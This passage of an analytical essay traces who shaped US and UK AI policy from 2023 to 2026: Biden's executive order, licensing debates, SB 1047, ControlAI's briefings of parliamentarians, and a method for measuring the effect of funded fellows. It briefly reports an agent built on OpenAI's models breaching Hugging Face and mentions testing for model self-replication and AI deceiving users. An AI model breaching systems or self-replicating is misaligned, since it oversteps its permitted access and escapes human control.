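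Support for the framework does not help identify its source either. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023), a statement by the Center for AI Policy, a safety-advocacy group, praised the framework and quoted similar praise from Microsoft's president.

### Collecting dated drafts and requests

The order's reporting duty is easier to trace than the framework because it has more distinctive features. Tracing it starts with putting the documents in date order. One of the earliest is *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a personal list by the man who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy.

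| Date in 2023 | Text | Main demands | Threshold for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April | Muehlhauser's list | Licences for large clusters and powerful models | No number for licensing |
| Probably spring | Unsigned licensing paper | Licences for chips, training and release | 10²⁷ bit operations |
| 16 May | Altman's testimony | Licensing or registration | Capability |
| 21 July | Companies' voluntary commitments | Testing and security | More powerful than existing models |
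| 19 September | Alstott's testimony | Reports, security and independent tests | 10²⁶ operations |
| 30 October | Executive order | Reports | 10²⁶ operations |

This list is missing the most important documents, which are the drafts of the order and whatever RAND sent to the White House. White House drafts are presidential records, which the public cannot request until five years after a president leaves office, so Biden's will stay closed until at least January 2030. A researcher can ask the Commerce Department for its copies now, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations. In September 2024 Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order, and a full answer would be more useful than any comparison of published texts.

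### Matching numbers and wording

Alstott's written testimony and the order Biden signed 41 days later both contain the figure 10²⁶. This is weaker evidence of a link than it seems, because Alstott described 10²⁶ as several times larger than any previous AI system, and anyone who wanted a round number just above the largest existing models might well have picked it.

Suppose the order was certain to contain 10²⁶ if RAND supplied the number, and White House staff working alone had a 50% chance of choosing it. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the match raises the probability that RAND supplied the number from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. But if Alstott was already working on the order in September, he may have taken 10²⁶ from a White House draft.

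The unsigned paper is older than the testimony. Its threshold of 10²⁷ bit operations may be closer to the order's than it looks. If one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the paper's threshold is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations. The thresholds for clusters are further apart. Alstott suggested 10,000 advanced chips, while reaching the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second would take at least 25,000 of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

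The matching legal basis is stronger evidence of a link. Few people would have thought of using the Defense Production Act to monitor AI training, and the unsigned paper itself calls the idea novel. The order also used the act to make companies report, which the paper described as possible under existing law, and left out the licences. But government lawyers knew the act well and could have had the same idea themselves.

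Published texts can also resemble each other because they deal with the same problem. The Trump administration had criticised Biden's AI safety policies, but in June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service found that some of its tasks were similar to those in Biden's order. This similarity does not show that the same people wrote both.

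### Looking for an earlier source

On 21 July 2023, three months before the order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their models tested before release, to protect unreleased weights, and to share information about risks with governments and each other.

The commitments and the order also name similar subjects for testing. The companies promised to pay particular attention to biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and control of physical systems, and models that copy themselves. Until official guidance was ready, the order required test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. These similar lists are a much more distinctive match than a round number, which suggests that this part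 of the order was based on the July text.

Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological and technological threats, defended RAND by pointing to the July commitments. He told VentureBeat that these already included the order's provisions on securing model weights, and that his centre's report on the subject had not affected the order's security rules. He is right that the idea predated the October order, but it also predated the commitments, since Muehlhauser's list had called for strict security for powerful models in April.

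Although companies signed the commitments, the White House negotiated them and may have written much of the text, so they don't settle the matter in the companies' favour. The order's legal duty to report, computing threshold and rule on clusters are absent from the commitments and closer to the safety-advocacy network's papers. On the published evidence, the order seems to take its subjects for testing from the July commitments and its reporting system from proposals that people in the network had been making since spring.

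Tracing the idea further back does not lead to a single author. Muehlhauser wrote that none of his ideas were original and that experts had begun drafting details for most of them. He sat on Anthropic's board at the time and later recommended the $10.5 million grant to RAND. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper, also proposed disclosure to regulators. By the time the White House was drafting its order, many people could have suggested a reporting duty.

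### Who held the pen

Biden was responsible for the order, and his staff decided what went into it. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the White House before joining RAND in 2022, so they knew how it drafted policy and probably knew some of the people doing it.

One of those people may have been Ben Buchanan, an AI adviser whom Matheny had brought in from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and that the government reimbursed it each month. Buchanan told the Examiner that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The documents show that Matheny recruited him to work on AI policy, but not whether he wrote any of the order.

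These connections would have made it easy for RAND to get its text into the order, which would mean that RAND set the agenda. They would also have made it natural for White House staff to call former colleagues with a technical question, in which case RAND was answering a request. Emails showing who wrote first would help distinguish between these explanations.

The differences between Alstott's testimony and the order suggest that RAND did not have the final say. He wanted independent tests and a way to stop unsafe models, and section 4.2 contains neither. White House lawyers may have thought the president lacked the power to require them, or other advisers may have objected.

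### What the officials wanted beforehand

Biden had been worried about AI since at least his meeting with company chiefs in May, and by July his staff had obtained the companies' commitments on testing and security. The staff probably needed help turning these promises into a legal duty, and RAND was well placed to give it.

RAND probably contributed to the reporting duty. Matheny claimed some influence on the order before it came out, RAND's spokesperson confirmed a role in the drafting, and the unsigned paper had suggested the same unusual use of the law. There is much less evidence that RAND wrote particular sentences, and the list of tests may well have come from the July commitments. As Tran and colleagues note, a rule that matches what one group wanted does not by itself show that the group captured the regulator.

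Even if RAND wrote all of section 4.2, that would not show that it made Biden's staff worried about AI, because officials who were already worried would also have welcomed a good draft. RAND could have caused some of the worry in other ways. In April 2023, for example, Matheny told senators that AI's potential to help develop cyber and biological weapons posed "grave risks", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

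## Using timing and disagreement to tell the influences apart

Comparing texts can help identify who supplied a rule, but not why officials wanted one. For that, it helps to look at dates and at where advocates and developers disagreed.

A cause has to come before its effect, so a fellow who started work in July cannot have caused a senator's alarm in May. The timing test is a hoop test, meaning it can rule out an influence but cannot confirm one.

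The disagreement test depends on advocates and developers asking for different things. Suppose a senator persuaded by advocates would call for a pause in AI development with probability 0.2, and one persuaded by a developer would do so with probability 0.02. If a senator called for a pause, the odds that advocates had persuaded the senator would then rise tenfold. If both kinds of senator were equally likely to call for licensing, a call for licensing would leave the odds unchanged. Silence about a pause would be only weak evidence, since most senators would stay silent whoever had persuaded them. If the two explanations started out equally likely, silence would lower the probability that advocates were responsible only from 0.5 to about 0.45.

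### Washington from ChatGPT to the end of 2023

| Date | Event | Main actors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | Release of ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| 23 January 2023 | Essay on being "freaked out" by AI | Representative Ted Lieu |
| 8 March | Senate testimony on AI risk | Jason Matheny of RAND |
| 14 March | Release of GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| 22 March | Open letter asking for a pause | Future of Life Institute |
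| April | Bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons | Lieu, Senator Ed Markey and others |
| 4 and 16 May | White House meeting; Altman's Senate testimony | Officials and developers |
| 30 May | Statement on the risk of extinction | Center for AI Safety and company leaders |
| 21 July | Voluntary commitments | White House and developers |
| Summer | Second class of fellows starts work | Horizon |
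| 13 September | First AI Insight Forum | Schumer and company leaders |
| 30 October | Executive order | Biden |
| November | Doubts about existential risk | Lieu |
| December | Consortium for open-source AI | Meta and IBM |

The summer's fellows could not have caused the alarm that spring, because Biden, Blumenthal and Hawley had all voiced unease by mid-May, before the fellows arrived. The three AI fellows from the first class who were already in government could have contributed to it.

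Advocates had other ways to reach officials. Matheny gave his warning six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, so he was not reacting to its launch. Eight days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

In May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with Open Philanthropy funding, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, it asked for no particular policy. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, though they could hardly have signed the pause letter.

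Advocates organised the extinction statement, but it would have made far less news if the heads of AI companies hadn't signed it. An official who was alarmed by it was reacting to both groups, so it makes little sense to ask which one deserves the credit.

### Officials who were worried before either side reached them

Lieu published *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (2023) less than eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. He had ChatGPT write the first paragraph, about autonomous weapons roaming the streets and devastating cyberattacks. Three days after the essay was published, he introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had also written, according to *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023). The New York Times dates his conversation with Altman about jobs to March, after both. On this evidence, using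 ChatGPT moved him to write, and he needed no briefing to use it.

But the harms he described in his own words were already happening. They included a crash involving a self-driving Tesla, radicalisation on social media, and facial recognition that misidentifies people with darker skin. He had spent more than two years on a facial recognition bill, with help from privacy and technology experts. So the essay is good evidence that he was alarmed about AI early, but not that he feared extinction. It also points to a third source of advice, the civil liberties specialists who had been talking to Congress for years.

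Anna Lenhart, a former House staffer, made a similar point about Congress as a whole in George Washington University's *What Washington should be doing to tackle AI risks* (2023): "Congress has been talking about [AI] harms forever." If any worry about AI counts, many officials were alarmed before developers or safety advocates reached them, but few were if only worry about catastrophe counts. Bill Foster may be one of those few, but he did not say precisely enough when his concern grew for anyone to check.

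Lieu had moved closer to the advocates by the summer. He was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before late 2024, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. If this was the Center for AI Safety's statement, he signed it after the pause letter and after the dinner he hosted for Altman, who also signed it. In August he told TIME that AI would become "a supersonic jet engine in a few years, with a personality". In September he spoke at a Brookings Institution webinar, also called *Frontier AI Regulation*, with Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director. By then Lieu was hearing from so many people that the order of events no longer helps to tell their influences apart.

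### Officials who heard the warnings and were not persuaded

Contact with either side often failed to produce alarm about catastrophe. Vice President Harris met the four chief executives in May 2023. According to Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), she vaguely criticised the focus on existential risk in a speech in Britain that November. Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, the senior Democrat on a subcommittee of the House Science Committee, called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Politico had found a fellow on that committee, though the fellow may have worked for the Republican majority.

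Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said he was concerned about existential risks but stressed AI already in use, such as software that sorts job applications. Politico noted that Booker, Harris and Foushee are all Black, and a scholar it interviewed argued that members of the Congressional Black Caucus would naturally focus on harms that fall on Black communities first. If so, officials' earlier concerns affected which warnings they took up, whoever delivered them.

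### Britain in 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and Chloe Smith, the science secretary, discussed safe AI development with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Their joint statement covered risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", as Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported. The Center for AI Safety published its statement six days later, so the Center's statement cannot have put extinction on Sunak's agenda.

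The companies may not have introduced the idea either. Britain's national AI strategy of September 2021 included a promise to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. By then, academic centres in Oxford and Cambridge had been studying extinction risk for years. British civil servants had therefore come across the idea, probably through people close to the safety-advocacy network, well before Sunak met the three company chiefs, though Sunak himself may not have thought about it.

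He acted quickly after the meeting. In June he announced plans for a global summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers at the time as "in a state of panic" and linked the mood to the extinction statement. Also in June, his government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its new AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had written in the Financial Times in April that the race towards "God-like AI" should slow down.

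In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce and announced its advisers. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, and Paul Christiano, who had worked on safety at OpenAI before founding a safety nonprofit. Christiano, like Blumenthal's fellow, is hard to assign to one camp. The Center for AI Safety became a partner organisation. But several members of the advisory board were national security officials, including the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

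A week later, Politico published Laurie Clarke's article *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, a month before Bordelon's article on the American fellows. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, cites Clarke's article in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, where it argues that existential worries had often overshadowed the material harms of corporate AI.

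The appointments show whom Sunak's government trusted once it was worried. They came after the May meeting and the plan for a summit, so they cannot explain either. Hogarth's essay could have influenced both, because it came out before the meeting and someone in Downing Street may have read it. The advisers could still have influenced what happened at the November summit.

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" before the Bletchley summit opened. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, then signed a declaration that AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Few of those governments had had anything like the American fellowships. But diplomats sign a host's wording for many reasons, so a signature is weak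 evidence of what a government believes.

Sunak's policy is better evidence of who influenced him than his warnings, which matched what both sides had told him. Shortly before the summit, he said that Britain would not rush to regulate, and he set up an institute to test models instead. This was closer to the voluntary cooperation that developers had offered than to the binding rules that many advocates wanted. But he led a party that generally dislikes regulation, so he might have chosen the same policy without the companies' influence.

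### ControlAI's briefings of parliamentarians

A later campaign in Britain is a clearer case of advocates approaching politicians one at a time. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, asked members of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures to sign a statement. lgonza reports that it had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 7 percent of MPs had signed.

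By the group's count, about 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before a meeting signed afterward. This is better evidence than a list of fellows because it records each politician's position before and after the meeting. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account by a ControlAI staff member, adds that parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive their users. That is what Haas's theory predicts, since people with no prior view should be the easiest to persuade.

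The figures have several weaknesses:

- **No comparison group.** Politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. Camp and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random which legislators to brief. ControlAI could do the same by inviting politicians in random order and comparing those it had met with those still waiting.
- **Signatures without meetings.** At 48.5 percent, 160 first meetings would yield about 78 signatures. More than a third of the 125 signatories therefore presumably came some other way, such as by email.
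- **Uncertain dates.** The staff member puts the first briefings in September 2024, ControlAI dates its systematic briefings from November, and lgonza starts counting in December. Starting in September would lower the rate from about eight signatures a month to about six.
- **Interested authors.** The people who wrote the assessment belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded. They disclosed this, and they were recommending more funding for the group.

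The first sentence of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* cites Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and "CEOs of leading AI companies" who made preventing extinction a priority. A politician can also sign out of respect for these people, without believing the statement. Here developers influence officials through advocates, since ControlAI was using what the company chiefs said in 2023 to win support for rules that many developers resist.

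Some supporters already knew about AI, including Viscount Camrose, who was minister for AI under Sunak. The staff member also acknowledges that other factors contributed to the change in Parliament, and ControlAI says that supporters began introducing their colleagues. If so, later signatories may have been swayed more by colleagues they trusted than by the briefing.

ControlAI's totals for several countries should be interpreted carefully. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counts 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026 and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. But only 18 members of Congress had attended briefings in about nine months, according to lgonza. In the other offices, ControlAI met staff.

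ControlAI's effect on the text of proposed laws is easier to establish. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the group drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Sobel already supported ControlAI, so the bill shows that the group wrote the policy but not whether it persuaded anyone.

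Developers and advocates were also talking to different people. Lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The backbenchers ControlAI briefed called for binding regulation, and the ministers companies met did not introduce it. We should expect this pattern if each side influenced the people it met, but also if neither did, because ministers have to worry about investment and backbenchers can sign things freely. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat* that by July 2026 the former Labour MP Luciana Berger, now in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's effort to have AI recognised as a security threat.

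### Licensing

In 2023, both safety advocates and OpenAI, the leading developer, supported licensing. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy included it in his list of policy ideas in April, and OpenAI's Sam Altman recommended it in May. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did the same soon afterwards, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. OpenAI also supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future highly capable models in a written statement reproduced in *AI labs' statements on governance*. Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan therefore cannot help us tell whether OpenAI or the advocates' network influenced them.

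It does help with IBM, which had opposed regulating the technology itself. The senators did not follow that advice.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Jack Clark, its policy head, reportedly disagreed with Altman about licensing, but he may have opposed licences in principle or only thought them premature. If he did disagree, Blumenthal was following one developer against another, and the test cannot treat the companies as a single influence. Crowell & Moring's *The Future is Here* reports that Blumenthal was still asking for ideas on licensing, testing and auditing at the July hearing where Amodei testified.

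The question of a pause distinguishes the two sides better, because the Future of Life Institute wanted one and developers kept training. Neither Biden's order nor the senators' framework included a pause. That is only slight evidence against the advocates' influence, because even a frightened senator might think a pause impossible to enforce (see the calculation above). Some institutions in the network were also unwilling to fund campaigns for a pause.

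Altman publicly reversed his position on licensing in May 2025, when he told senators that requiring prior government approval of models would be "disastrous", according to Tech Brew (2025). Since then, OpenAI has disagreed with the advocates who still want licensing. An official who proposes licences today is therefore not following OpenAI's current advice, though he may remember that it used to support them.

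### California's SB 1047

The sharpest disagreement was over SB 1047, a bill State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

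The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The AI Now Institute observes that OpenAI's Sam Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in fifteen months. The timing fits OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, though neither side treated that bill as minor.

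California legislators passed SB 1047 in August 2024, siding with the safety advocates against most of the developers. Governor Newsom sided with the developers and vetoed it on 29 September. Since the two sides wanted opposite outcomes, the bill's passage and veto are much better evidence about influence over policy than anything from Washington in 2023.

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is poor evidence about what he believed. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener, the bill's author, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He may have said this to make the veto easier to accept, but a governor who shared all of Wiener's fears could have given the same reason. Votes for the bill are also poor evidence about belief, since some legislators probably supported it because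 a respected colleague had written it.

Senator Mike Rounds shows how much a person's fears about AI can differ from the policy he supports. In December 2023 he told reporters that a biological war using AI "keeps me up at night". He also said he would not put significant brakes on American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead, according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Advocates often described the danger he feared, though Amodei had described it to the Senate too, and Rounds's policy suited the companies. His votes and bills alone would not reveal his fear, and his words, without that record, would suggest he was likely to do more about it than he was.

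### The 2024 reversal

In the spring of 2024, Politico reported that lawmakers were backing away from their more worried statements. It attributed the change to a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, smaller AI companies, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The campaign's members argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would give America's lead to China.

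Politico gave three main examples. Lieu, by then co-chair of a House task force on AI, said that if people were scared of advanced models, "okay, maybe we should be scared", but that he needed to know what harm a law would prevent. The task force's chair, Jay Obernolte of California, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of talks with IBM and its allies. He said colleagues had become more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots". Senator Todd Young said that the more people learned about some models, the more comfortable they were with the steps government had already taken.

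The timing counts against the Meta and IBM campaign as the source of Lieu's doubts, because he voiced them the month before the companies launched their consortium. In November 2023, at a Capitol screening of a Future of Life Institute film about AI and nuclear war, Emilia Javorsky of the institute urged him to restrict open-source models. He would not commit to doing so. A few minutes later he told Politico he was not sure that AI posed such threats, and asked why so few groups pressed him about bias in facial recognition. The campaign had already begun in some form, since IBM's head of government affairs was complaining that November of "a cabal to kill open-source AI". But Lieu's objection was what we would expect from his January essay, and it was not IBM's argument about China.

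Obernolte was not obviously alarmed to begin with. He has a master's degree in AI from UCLA and competed in AI contests as a teenager, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), so he had the training to judge the claims himself. His meetings with IBM may have persuaded him, or IBM may have been spending its time on an ally, as Hall and Deardorff would predict. We would need an earlier statement in which he feared a catastrophe to call his position a reversal.

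Young's explanation is ordinary learning, and officials did have new information to learn from. By 2024 people had used GPT-4 for a year without disaster, and critics had challenged the evidence on bioweapons. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that one study's chatbot answers contained only what anyone could find on Google. Young also mentioned the steps government had already taken, which could have made officials calmer without changing their minds about the danger.

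Learning and lobbying should produce different patterns among members. If members learned from experience, those who never met IBM should have calmed down about as much as those who did, and they should cite tests or the lack of incidents. If the campaign moved them, they should have calmed down after meetings and should talk about China and lost business. Politico's three examples cannot settle which happened, because a reporter looking for the campaign's effects would tend to interview people who had heard from it.

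Lobbying totals don't help much to tell the influences apart either. The number of organisations lobbying on AI nearly tripled to 460 in 2023 and was 462 in 2024, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts 2,136 individual lobbyists hired to work on AI in 2023. Lobbying therefore grew fastest in a year when alarm was also growing. Some of those lobbyists were probably worried about AI, and others came because Congress had started talking about it.

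Lawmakers and lobbyists told ABC News that the industry's efforts to educate Congress had worked, since no bill to regulate AI was advancing. But Congress fails to pass most bills, and lobbyists like to take credit. A Washington researcher gave Politico another explanation for fading concern. Scary claims can impress a policymaker in the first two meetings, the researcher said, but without something to do about them, "it falls off their mind".

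### Whether the fellows stayed

If a fellow was keeping Young worried, Young's concern should have faded after the fellow left. If it faded while the fellow was still there, the fellow's presence was not enough to sustain it. The public record does not establish which happened. A fellow who started a one-year term in July 2023 would still have been in the office when Politico interviewed Young, but one who started in February might have left. The reports Young's supervisor made to the Senate should give the dates. The answer would matter less than usual here, because Young's fellow worked mainly on biotechnology.

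Accounts of Politico's 2023 list do not mention a fellow in Lieu's or Obernolte's office. If neither had one, a fellow's arrival cannot explain Lieu's earlier alarm, and a fellow's departure cannot explain the two men's remarks.

### After the change of administration in 2025

The second Trump administration brought in officials who distrusted both the network and Anthropic. According to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025), Clark published an essay in October 2025 arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that suited it. He also blamed a "doomer industrial complex" for public hostility to AI.

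Critics accused Open Philanthropy of paying for some of the agreement among leaders that AI posed unprecedented risks. Open Philanthropy replied, in a statement to Fortune (2025), that leaders "across the political spectrum" shared its view of those risks.

The timing test is stronger when officials are hostile to the advocates, because advocates are less likely to be the reason that people who dismiss them become worried. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was concerned in 2026 about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was receptive, and that this helped to reopen communication with the company. Bessent's concern therefore came before the renewed contact. He may still have learned about the model from what Anthropic published, so the company is a more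 likely source of his concern than any fellow, and the model itself is the most likely of the three.

In August 2026 David Sacks, who had left his post as a White House adviser that year, attacked Amodei's support for regulation as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He warned of long waits for testing and approval, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). On this question Anthropic is now closer to the advocates than to OpenAI's 2025 position, so an official who favours prior approval could have got the idea from either Anthropic or the advocates.

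The calm of 2024 had ended by 15 July 2026, when Lieu said he was "still freaked out by AI", according to his office's *Artificial Intelligence*. Six days later OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and two days after that Lieu introduced a bill to require a shutdown capability in the most powerful systems. The disclosure may have affected when he introduced the bill, but he was already worried before it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that in October he still rejected slowing AI development.

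Obernolte also introduced a bill that July, with Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it grew out of a June draft and covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. He had become readier to regulate advanced AI than he sounded in 2024, but he had not adopted licensing, which Altman and the advocates had both recommended to Congress in 2023.

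## Comparing offices with and without funded fellows

If a senator becomes alarmed about AI while a fellow is in the office, the timing alone doesn't show whether the fellow or ChatGPT was responsible. Comparing offices could help, because every office in Congress could use ChatGPT but only some had a fellow. If offices with fellows became more alarmed than similar offices without them over the same months, the fellows may explain the difference. No published study appears to have made this comparison for AI fellows. The closest evidence comes from experiments on state legislators and research on ordinary congressional aides.

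### The calculation

A researcher first chooses a measure of urgency, such as the number of statements an office makes each quarter about serious risks from AI. She averages it for both groups of offices, before and after the fellows arrive, and then calculates:

Effect of fellows = (after − before, in offices with fellows) − (after − before, in offices without fellows)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes permanent differences between offices, because a senator who has always talked a lot about technology does so in both periods. It also removes the effect of anything that changes all the offices by the same amount, such as the release of a new AI model.

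The comparison gives the right answer only if offices with and without fellows would have changed equally had no fellow come. There is reason to doubt that officials' views moved so evenly in 2023. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. It rose 25 points among Republicans, to 68 percent, and 9 points among Democrats, to 84 percent.

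Few if any of these local officials could have had an AI fellow. So a study that looked only at offices with fellows could easily credit the fellows with a general rise. And if the offices with fellows were mostly Republican and the others mostly Democratic, a gap of up to 16 points could appear even if the fellows had no effect.

Comparing Republicans only with Republicans deals with that problem. This comparison probably matters more for recent years, since AI policy in the states became partisan after appearing bipartisan at first, a shift that *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines.

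### An invented example

Suppose 12 Senate offices take fellows and 88 do not, and a researcher counts each office's statements about AI risk.

| Offices | Number | Statements per quarter before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With fellows | 12 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Without fellows | 88 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The estimated effect is 2.0 − 1.0, or one extra statement per office per quarter. But offices differ, and a few talkative senators could produce a gap of that size by chance. If the changes within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2.0, the standard error of the estimate is 2.0 × √(1/12 + 1/88), or about 0.62. To be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level, an estimate has to be about twice its standard error, or 1.2 here, and this one is only 1.0. The data are compatible with anything from a decrease of 0.2 statements to an increase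 of 2.2.

The fellows' true effect would have to be about 1.7 for a study of this size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the effect were 1.0, the study would miss it more than 60 percent of the time. Finding no effect would therefore be weak evidence that fellows had no influence.

Adding comparison offices hardly helps when only 12 offices have fellows. If the comparison used only the four senators whom Politico named in 2023, the effect would have to be nearly three statements a quarter to be detectable. Using all 15 congressional placements that the Washington Examiner counted in 2025, against the other 520 members, would lower that to about 1.5.

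Another problem with the invented figures is that statements tripled in both groups. If ChatGPT alone would have tripled every office's statements, the offices with fellows would have reached 3.0 anyway, and the fellows' effect would be zero. The researcher should decide before seeing the results whether to expect equal increases in number or in percentage. Better still, she could use comparison offices that also started at about 1.0, because both methods would then give the same answer.

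Even if the effect really is 1.0, fellows would not be the main reason for the rise, since they would account for only 12 of the 112 additional statements the 100 offices make each quarter. The other 100 statements might come from company briefings, the news, ChatGPT itself or the safety-advocacy network's think tanks, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

The fellows' share could be larger than the calculation suggests if their senators influenced other senators. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, about briefing some 75 state legislators on real bills. According to the Center's summary of his work, lawmakers take cues from their best-informed colleagues. If a fellow alarmed Martin Heinrich and Heinrich then alarmed other senators, offices without fellows would become more worried too, and the calculation would subtract that part of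 the fellow's influence.

### Why some offices get fellows

The most serious threat to the comparison is that offices already alarmed about AI ask for fellows. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, interviewed ten fellows from TechCongress, a fellowship for technologists, and seven of the senior aides who supervised them. The interviewees attributed seven of ten decisions to take a fellow to the member's committee assignments. This makes the problem somewhat easier to address, because committee assignments are public and a researcher can compare members of the same committee.

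An office's own interest in AI is harder to allow for. One supervisor told Shorr that Congress will hire more technical people as the press covers technology more, since politicians "naturally chase the news". A senator who reacted strongly to the news about ChatGPT might have requested a fellow and started giving speeches about AI in the same month. His office would then have changed more than others even without the fellow.

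Selection can also hide a fellow's influence. An office is most likely to want help when it is unusually busy with AI, for example just before a major hearing. After the hearing, it would normally make fewer statements about AI. If a fellow kept the number steady, the calculation might show no increase.

Early hosts may be unusual in other ways. Alberts and colleagues (2025) recall that when California began placing scientists with policymakers, it was hard to find policymakers who wanted one, because legislators often thought scientists arrogant and narrow-minded. Those who took one presumably thought better of experts and may have been easier for experts to persuade. Congress was keener to host fellows by the time Open Philanthropy started its programme, as the competition for TechCongress fellows shows.

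That competition also makes the comparison harder, because a fellow with seven offers can pick the member who seems most likely to act on AI. Political scientists faced the same problem when studying ordinary staff. In 1973, John Kingdon noticed that legislators' votes closely matched their aides' positions, and he attributed this mainly to aides and members choosing each other for their shared views. He later conceded that aides might have more influence than he had thought, according to *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2017).

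### Offices with several advisers

The calculation treats an office as either having a fellow or not, but some offices have had several. Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had a Horizon fellow and another partly funded by technology companies. Richard Blumenthal had a TechCongress fellow in 2018 and a Horizon fellow in 2023. Ron Wyden had TechCongress fellows in 2017 and 2021 and an AAAS fellow in 2023. Offices like these seem to want technical advice regardless of who pays for it.

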